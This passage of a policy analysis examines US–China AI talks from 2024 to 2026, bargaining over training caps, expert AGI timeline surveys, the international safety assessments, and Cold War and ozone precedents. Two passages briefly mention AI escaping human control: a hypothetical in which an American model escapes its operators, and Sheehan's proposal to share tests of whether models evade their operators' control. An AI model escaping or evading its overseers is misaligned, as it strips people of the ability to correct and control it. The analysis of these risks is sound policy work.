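A state that wants to spread AI through industry, as Beijing does, may value chips more than its rival's restraint. Suppose such a state is the follower in AI and would lose 10 units from a training cap that it thinks prevents no danger. It would refuse the cap alone but accept it with chips worth 15 units. The leader values the follower's restraint at 30 units, but it will refuse the deal if it puts the expected loss from the follower secretly using the chips to train decisive AI at 40. If inspections reduce that expected loss to 10, the follower gains 5 units and the leader gains 20, even though they still disagree about the threshold.

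Beijing may want American chips less than this example assumes. After Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying the chips. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that remarks by Lutnick suggested Nvidia had not sold any to China. If Beijing prefers to build its own industry, offering it chips will do little to persuade it to show restraint.

States that believe in a decisive threshold could bargain more easily if they had less to fear from coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the danger of an all-out race by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

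States could reach some agreements without deciding whether AGI would bring dominance. One example is the "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose, in which leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

### What would change each side's mind

One strong or weak model should not do much to settle the dispute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns readers against adopting its view merely because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect powerful AI, so high benchmark scores do not refute their view. Evidence about what happens after models improve would be more useful.

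| What to watch | Would support a threshold | Would support gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag | It grows as leaders automate research | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Speed of AI research | It keeps rising as AI leads more of the work | It levels off even when AI leads most tasks |
| Open-ended research | Experts accept agents' papers and build on them | Agents keep failing to choose and judge good questions |
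| Economic growth | The state with the best AI pulls far ahead | States that use AI widely gain, whoever built it |
| Military tests | A rival cannot counter a new ability for years | Rivals copy or block it within months |

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the open-ended research tests regularly with better models. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast countries deploy AI, how heavily they invest in hardware and how much models improve through use, because these could show whether leads have begun to grow.

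Outsiders are already examining the speed of research. In a September evaluation, METR (2026) tried to assess whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, so a skeptical foreign government might not accept the summary as independent.

Conclusive evidence could also come too late to act on. In Sytsma's simulations of extreme divergence, the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader's income was five times its own. Even the strongest effort prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12 percent of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93 percent without it. A government that waits for proof before bargaining therefore takes a much larger risk if AI does have a decisive threshold.

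## What held back the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China began negotiating about AI without settling whether it has a decisive threshold. Between May 2024 and November 2026 they produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on what either country may build. Mismatched beliefs about AI timelines could explain this modest result, but so could distrust, competition over chips and models, or domestic politics. These explanations differ on when the talks should have progressed and when they should have stalled.

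### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Fudan University traces the talks to Biden and Xi's meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement and announced no project. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

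Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

The next agreement took 18 months. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue during this period, when talks about AI dealt mostly with chips and computing power. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said that he wanted some, but that it was hard to add them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent, his treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors,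 such as terrorist groups.

On September 20, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

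When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. The next day, Bessent gave the only specific example, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but Bessent did not define "major".

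### Two versions of each agreement

The two governments have described their meetings differently from the start.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks, with concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks, with objections to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A fact sheet that leaves out AI | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
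| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Coordination on AI's security risks, and human control of AI |

The White House's May fact sheet listed Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef but did not mention the AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue two days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing may have valued the dialogue more than Washington did, or Washington may have been reluctant to publicize it.

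In September the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Chinese state television's list of the summit's eight outcomes doesn't include that agreement, and it puts the AI dialogue seventh. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi talks about AI and only Trump talks about super intelligence. That account doesn't mention the military pledge either, so the only evidence for the pledge is Bessent's statement.

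The governments also want different things from the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that it must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry said at a briefing that it was willing to use the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Sputnik, a foreign reporter at the briefing said the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings, than the Chinese one, which also covers ethical rules.

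It is unclear when the dialogue began. Both governments promised a "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first. But according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on October 8 when the first meeting would take place, and the ministry told the reporter to ask the department responsible.

Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session or rules out one later in the month.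 If the governments count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, its most specific result was the military pledge.

### Converging beliefs or visible dangers

If mismatched timelines were the main obstacle, officials would probably have argued about how soon AI would become dangerous and made progress as their expectations converged. The Geneva talks offer some support for this, since the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese sent people with other priorities. Singer argues that by 2026 both sides recognized these risks. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

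But two governments can agree that a danger is serious without agreeing on when it will arrive. The choice of delegates for Geneva may also have had little to do with forecasts. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Chinese regulators became more worried about losing control of AI between September 2024 and September 2025, yet no dialogue followed. In September 2026 the two presidents sounded further apart than ever. Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Soon after the summit, Trump compared fears about AI to hoaxes. The two still agreed to set up the dialogue and the channel.

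The spread of software flaws found by AI fits the timing better. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks at scale. When he announced the talks on CNBC, he described Mythos as a sudden jump in ability. By September, China's minister of state security was warning about Mythos too.

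The subjects of the talks support the same conclusion. Bessent's protocol, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods all address what models can do now or could do after their next release, so none depends on a forecast of when decisive AI will arrive.

This explanation calls for caution for two reasons. First, every agreement after Geneva came out of a meeting between presidents, and those meetings also dealt with trade and Taiwan. Trump might well have gone to Beijing if Mythos had never existed, in which case the software flaws only helped put AI on the agenda. An agreement reached between summits, soon after a serious incident, would be better evidence. Second, the nuclear statement predates these models, so not every agreement required a visible new danger.

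A visible danger can also change officials' beliefs about timelines. An official who sees a model find thousands of flaws may conclude that AGI is closer than they had thought, and support talks for that reason rather than because of the danger itself. To tell the two reasons apart, an observer would need to know what the official expected before and after, and neither government has published that.

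Neither government's published accounts mention a proposal to cap AI training. Mismatched timelines may have prevented such a proposal, or neither side may have wanted one. The talks show that governments can agree on modest measures without sharing beliefs about timelines, but they don't show whether a mismatch would prevent agreement on binding limits.

### Promises that are hard to check

If distrust were the main obstacle, we would expect the two governments to agree only on measures that leave them little worse off if the other side cheats. Their agreements so far fit this well, because a country that ignores a warning system or skips a meeting gains almost nothing over its rival.

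A country might gain an advantage by breaking the military pledge, because letting AI launch attacks without human approval might help it react faster in a war. Its rival could not easily tell whether a person or a program had given the order. The two presidents could still endorse the pledge because it did not require either of them to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

The incident channel quickly raised practical questions. Before the Washington summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, but the White House did not define an "incident" when it announced the channel. Berkowitz (2026) also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel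 or what would happen after an alert.

A government may hesitate to send such an alert. If an American model escaped its operators' control, warning Beijing would help China prepare but might also reveal how to make the model fail again. One reason to send the alert anyway, given in a text from Tsinghua University, is that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

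Distrust explains the weakness of the agreements better than their timing, because nothing suggests that the two governments trusted each other more in 2026 than in 2024. In the interview where Bessent praised the military pledge, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks.

### Competition over chips and models

In May, Trump attributed the difficulty of adding guardrails to competition with China. He did not say that the danger was remote. Sarah Kreps similarly told ABC News in September that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a means of competing. Agreeing on AI timelines would not remove this conflict of interests.

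Chips are the most concrete part of that conflict. If they were the main obstacle, Beijing would demand chips in return for safety measures, and the talks would improve when Washington loosened its export controls and stall when it tightened them. The Geneva talks fit this prediction, because the Chinese delegation wanted relief from the controls. The 2026 sequence initially fits too, since Trump had announced the H200 sales five months before he went to Beijing.

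New chip restrictions did not stop the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles but said that the two sides were still in contact about the leaders' meeting, according to China News Service. Trump and Xi met three days later as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found that the disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved, so they had limited the relationship without stopping the talks.

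China may not want American chips enough to bargain for them. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s, although he thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind.

The two countries also argue about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This dispute did not prevent an agreement either, since the leaders agreed on the dialogue less than three weeks after the accusation. It would matter more to a cap on training, because a country could respect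 the cap and still catch up through distillation.

Shenzhen is stronger evidence about the role of chips than the general weakness of the agreements is. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives timelines, distrust, chips and domestic politics a 25 percent chance each of being the main obstacle. Any of the four would make weak agreements likely, so seeing them barely changes these figures. But suppose the analyst also thinks a new agreement just after tighter chip controls has a 30 percent chance if chips are the main obstacle and a 70 percent chance otherwise. After Shenzhen, the analyst should lower the probability for chips from 25 to 12.5 percent.

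### Politics at home

If domestic politics were the main obstacle, progress should depend on who holds office and which officials run the talks. The long gap after Lima fits this explanation, because it coincided with the change from Biden to Trump. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the talks planned for September would be the first on AI under Trump.

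The people in charge had also changed. Biden's National Security Council and State Department led the American side in Geneva, opposite a Chinese foreign ministry department that mainly handles relations with North America. In 2026 Bessent and He, who also ran the trade talks, took over. Bessent worries about attacks on banks, which gives him a direct reason to want an incident channel. But Bessent has less reason to bring up a cap on training, which would restrict the American companies whose lead he calls the best defence against Chinese models.

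Domestic politics may also explain the chip restrictions that Lutnick's Commerce Department announced before Shenzhen, after his dispute with Bessent. Bessent later played down the dispute and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect political changes in Washington to further test the US–China relationship.

Politics explains the pace of the talks better than it explains their subject. If the two presidents had only wanted a friendly summit, they could have announced more student exchanges. That motive does not easily explain why they chose warnings about AI incidents, or why Trump agreed to them while dismissing the dangers in public.

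### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes an approach that avoids most of these obstacles. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. Binding agreements would be a bonus, though Sheehan thinks agreements with real force are probably impossible for now.

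The talks would help both countries build safer systems, mainly by letting them share ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators' control. They would also show each government what precautions the other is taking. Sheehan expects that without that information, leaders in both countries will assume their rival is ignoring safety in order to win.

Some testing methods could help a rival build the dangerous ability they are meant to detect. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique, even with an adversary, if it improves safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from Chinese regulators, who have required companies to register and test models without greatly slowing innovation.

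Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, he thinks the Americans could soon find out whether they have thought about it by asking detailed questions. Like Singer, he rejects trading chips for safety. He doubts that a government would do difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession, and says the United States should walk away if chips are all that Beijing wants.

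This requires little agreement about timelines. Suppose a round of testing costs a government 3 units and prevents an accident that would cost it 50. The test is worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of the accident is above 6 percent. One government might put it at 10 percent and the other at 60 percent, and both would run the test without discussing their forecasts. But a government that put the chance at 4 percent would skip the test, so each side still has to believe the danger is real.

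Parallel action works less well when safety measures are burdensome and mainly protect other countries. Suppose a one-year pause sets back the country that pauses by 20 units and benefits each of the two countries by 15. If both pause, each gains 30 and comes out 10 ahead. A country that pauses alone ends up 5 behind, so neither will pause alone out of self-interest. They would need a binding agreement, which brings back the problems of trust and verification. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

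## Whether expert surveys and shared scientific assessments can narrow the gap

Sheehan's parallel approach works only with a government that already believes the danger is real. Experts might persuade a government that doubts it. But a Chinese official would have little reason to trust a panel whose forecasts depended on its members' nationalities.

### Forecasts by country

The first large survey of AI researchers found a wide national gap. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 who replied in 2016 collectively gave this an even chance of happening within 45 years. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 for those in North America.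 The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

This reverses the common view today that Washington expects AGI soon and Beijing is in less of a hurry. But the survey did not cover officials, and many of the Asian respondents worked or studied outside Asia. The gap also depended on the question. Both groups thought AI would be able to replace truck drivers in just over ten years, but they were 64 years apart on when it would be able to replace every worker.

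The national gap shrank in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that in 2019, researchers who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49 percent shorter than those who had studied in North America. But when the analysis also accounted for how the questions were framed, only the framing significantly predicted the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that by 2023 the gap between Asia and the other regions was down to 11 years.

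In that 2023 survey, the wording of the question affected forecasts more than geography did. Researchers asked for the year when human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave one 17 years away. When researchers were instead asked for probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied a date 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that asking about the full automation of labour instead of human-level AI moved the median by more than 69 years. Two governments could therefore survey the same researchers and get dates decades apart if they worded their questions differently.

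The newest forecasts show how much experts disagree when nationality is not the issue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a standing panel in April and May 2026 about AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a top-10-percent professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying these by the 80 percent gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

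Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. It differs from the panel's AGI, but the difference in definitions can hardly account for a gap of 23 years.

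Experts on a single panel also disagree widely. In an earlier round of the same survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The highest tenth of estimates were 95 percent or more, and the lowest tenth were 10 percent or less.

Chinese opinion is similarly divided. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy communities, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of calls for a slowdown but do not reject them outright. If opinion within each country varies this much, a government can find reputable experts to support almost any timeline it prefers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that foreign policy experts broadly agree that the world faces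 profound uncertainty without agreed rules, but this does not give negotiators a date to work with.

### How past forecasts have fared

A good track record might give governments a reason to prefer some forecasters over others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

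The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most predictions. By September it had scored 94 percent.

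But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. A government that considers AI an ordinary technology could accept all of Todd's findings and conclude that its own view had held up well.

Some forecasts were closer, and at least one predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, were 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

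Expert opinion has also been slow to move. Nine months after first asking experts how important AI would be by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question, and the average answer had risen by only 0.2 levels on a scale that goes up to 10. Answering another of its questions, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

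An assessment that summarised expert opinion would have this lag too. Governments cannot safely adjust for it by moving every date forward, because forecasters may already have adjusted. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

### What the international assessments say

A scientific assessment can do more than take an average of people's guesses, because its experts review the evidence, argue over it and explain where they still disagree. Two bodies do this for AI on behalf of many governments.

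The older assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired it. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by an update on new capabilities that October. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel for the second edition, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The British government commissioned that edition, and the AI Security Institute houses the report's secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

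The newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, must report every year. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 to three-year terms, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that its members come from all five UN regional groups. They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Briton, who serve as individuals, not on behalf of their governments.

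| | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 96 experts | More than 100 experts | 40 members |
| United States | Backed it | Declined to back it | Voted against appointing the members |
| China | Backed it | Backed it | Voted for the members |
| United Kingdom | Ran it | Ran it | Voted for the members |

None of the three reports gives a date for AGI. The 2025 safety report recorded that different experts thought AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The 2026 edition described it as plausible that progress through 2030 would level off, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) divides the future into the short, medium and long term without giving years. It places self-improving AI in the long term, whereas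 Burnham warned of a tipping point only five months later.

Officials who expect decisive AI in four years and officials who expect it in thirty could both endorse all three reports. This makes the reports easier to agree on but less useful for finding out whether two governments expect the same timeline.

The reports also differ in how they present disagreement. The 2025 safety report described the opposing views. For example, it recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The UN panel's members affirm broad agreement with their report, but none has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members doubted which points.

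The UN report is more helpful on economic growth, where it traces most of the disagreement among experts to how labour markets will absorb AI, not to whether AI will advance. A similar finding about decisive AI would help negotiators see whether they were arguing about the technology's arrival or its effects. Another useful model comes from climate science, where reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) define "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent. If AI assessors also gave such words fixed probabilities, one government could no longer read "plausible" as 10 percent while another read it as 60 percent.

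Bengio chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so a sceptical government might not treat agreement between the bodies as independent confirmation.

American support is also weaker than it was in 2025. In the United Nations announcement of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to "use this shared evidence to act together". Days after the report's release, all 193 member states met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the United States and China moving further apart that summer. The US government may have been objecting to the United Nations' role more than to the science, since it had backed the British-run report the year before.

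### Whether expert bodies change what governments want

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence diplomacy. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. Leaders facing an unfamiliar problem turn to these experts, who have the most influence once they hold government posts and can shape policy from day to day.

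Haas developed the idea by studying pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first distrusted a regional clean-up plan, but its position softened after marine scientists and environmental officials gained influence at home. Critics reply that governments choose which experts to hire. If Algeria's leaders had already begun to care about pollution, the experts may have gained influence because of that change.

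Haas's theory also requires experts to agree with one another, but they disagree about AI timelines. They come closer to agreement on narrower subjects. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to Anthropic's, so a shared community may be forming around testing.

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but each wanted to know first whether it could catch the other cheating. Scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War spent seven weeks in Geneva that summer working out how to detect explosions. They concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, with some visits to suspicious sites, could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

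The conference prompted President Eisenhower to offer test ban negotiations the day after it ended. Talks began on October 31, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

But the experts' estimate for underground explosions depended heavily on a single American test. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, and US scientists raised their estimate of the smallest explosion the network could reliably identify to about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators suspected a political motive and did not want to reopen the conclusions. When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new data meant. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

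The Geneva conference is the strongest of these cases for shared assessment, though politics also played a part. Both governments already had reasons to talk, because Moscow had announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958 and the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. The experts also bargained over the number of posts. The Americans had wanted about 650 and the Soviets 100 to 110, and the British helped to find a number in between. Even so, the experts gave diplomats a common starting point within two months.

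An AI assessment would be harder. Between 1958 and 1959, one new set of data undid the agreement even though the physics of an explosion had not changed. An estimate of what AI can do may become wrong within months because the technology itself has changed.

Supporters of scientific panels cite the ozone case most often. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. The following year an international panel of scientists linked the gases to the ozone hole over Antarctica, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. Britain had resisted deep cuts in 1987, but within two years it supported a phase-out.

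The timing suggests that the science mattered. But the main British producer was developing substitutes by then, which made it much easier for the British government to accept the findings. The US Environmental Protection Agency had also estimated that the treaty's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs. With benefits that large, a government could gain by signing even if it was badly wrong about the science.

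Governments have responded less consistently to the IPCC, whose findings cost more to act on. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. His administration then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to review the science. The academy largely agreed with the IPCC, but Bush still refused to join. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for a UN climate conference to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Britain asked its advisers what the same report meant for its targets, and in 2019 it passed a law requiring net zero emissions by 2050.

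A government may accept scientific findings and still reject a remedy because of what it would lose. Oil exporters, for example, had more to lose from rapid emissions cuts than Britain did. For a country that hoped to win the AI race, a cap on training compute would be more like climate policy than like the phase-out of CFCs, because there is no ready substitute for leading in AI.

### What shared evidence can fix

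Shared scientific assessments are good at closing gaps that arise because one government has evidence the other lacks. Suppose two governments both put the chance of decisive AI arriving within ten years at 20 percent. One then sees a finding that is three times as likely if decisive AI will arrive in that time as if it won't, and raises its estimate to 43 percent. If it shares the finding and the other government trusts it, their estimates will match again.

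A shared assessment narrows the gap less when governments have different priors. Suppose the earlier forecasters in Washington and Beijing, who put the chance at 60 and 20 percent, have already seen the same evidence. Even if both accept a new finding, they may interpret it differently.

| How they read the new finding | Washington | Beijing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing it | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
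| Both: 3 times as likely if decisive AI is coming | 82% | 43% | 39 points |
| Both: 20 times as likely | 97% | 83% | 13 points |
| Washington: 3 times as likely; Beijing: no evidence either way | 82% | 20% | 62 points |

A fairly strong finding leaves the gap almost unchanged, even when both forecasters fully accept it. Only overwhelming evidence brings their estimates close together. If they disagree about what the finding means, the gap grows. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, no deal was possible once the leader's estimate exceeded the follower's by more than 50 points, so the gap in the last row would end the talks if Washington were the leader.

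Two officials could easily draw different conclusions from the same rise in a model's coding ability. One might conclude that AI will soon automate AI research, and the other that it will be a useful tool for programmers. An assessment's organizers could reduce this problem by asking experts in advance what they would expect to see if each view were correct.

Secret laboratory results also limit shared assessments. The UN panel's members point out that only developers can see fully into their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Measurements by bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute provide some of the missing information. But a panel that relies on published research will usually describe models that the leading companies have already surpassed internally.

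Evidence from inside an AI company can change forecasts substantially, as it did for the AI Futures Project. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then used company records to estimate a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps 80 percent of it due to AI, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027. They may have overreacted, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold, and the forecasters warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors.

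Since Beijing cannot inspect such records itself, an international panel could send a few trusted members to examine them and publish only a conclusion, if both governments approved those members. But when rivals are racing and no deal is in prospect, even a truthful disclosure can increase the danger by revealing that they are close.

### When it helps not to know who will win

Some uncertainty can make agreement easier. People who don't know how a rule will affect them have a reason to choose a fair one. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), and the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements.

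In the example of a leader and a follower, racing was worth 72 units to the leader and 8 to the follower when the chance of decisive AI was 80 percent. If neither state knows which it will be, and each gives itself an even chance of leading, racing is worth 40 units to each. Both would therefore accept half of the 100 units. Once an assessment identifies the leader, that state will refuse an equal split and demand at least 72.

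Even if both states know which of them leads, any division that gives the leader between 72 and 92 units still suits them both. But the follower's legislature or public might reject such an unequal treaty, and equal limits are simpler to write and check.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory on the Moon, is a possible precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it two years before the first landing, when neither could be sure of getting there first. However, they also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had much prospect of using lunar territory.

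Even partial uncertainty about who will lead can help two states agree, but only if both recognise it. In this example, a state will accept an equal split if it puts its own chance of leading below about 66 percent. If both states put theirs at 80 percent, racing is worth about 59 units to each, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both.

Uncertainty about who will gain from a rule can help states agree to it, but it helps less when they believe AI will be decisive. States often accept general trade rules because they expect to win some disputes and lose others over the years. A state that expects one AI race to settle the balance of power permanently cannot count on its losses evening out.

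Uncertainty about who will win the race affects cooperation differently from uncertainty about where the danger starts. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players stopped cooperating when they were too unsure of the threshold for disaster. An assessment would therefore help most if it narrowed estimates of where the danger starts without identifying the likely winner.

Narrowing the gap through shared assessments would be difficult, because much of the evidence about danger also reveals who is ahead. The UN panel's report includes an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China has 15 percent. An American official who thinks computing power will decide the race could take those figures as a reason to reject equal limits. A Chinese official who thinks the country that uses AI most widely will win could read the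 same figures and still expect China to win.

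## Agreements that take effect when AI reaches a milestone

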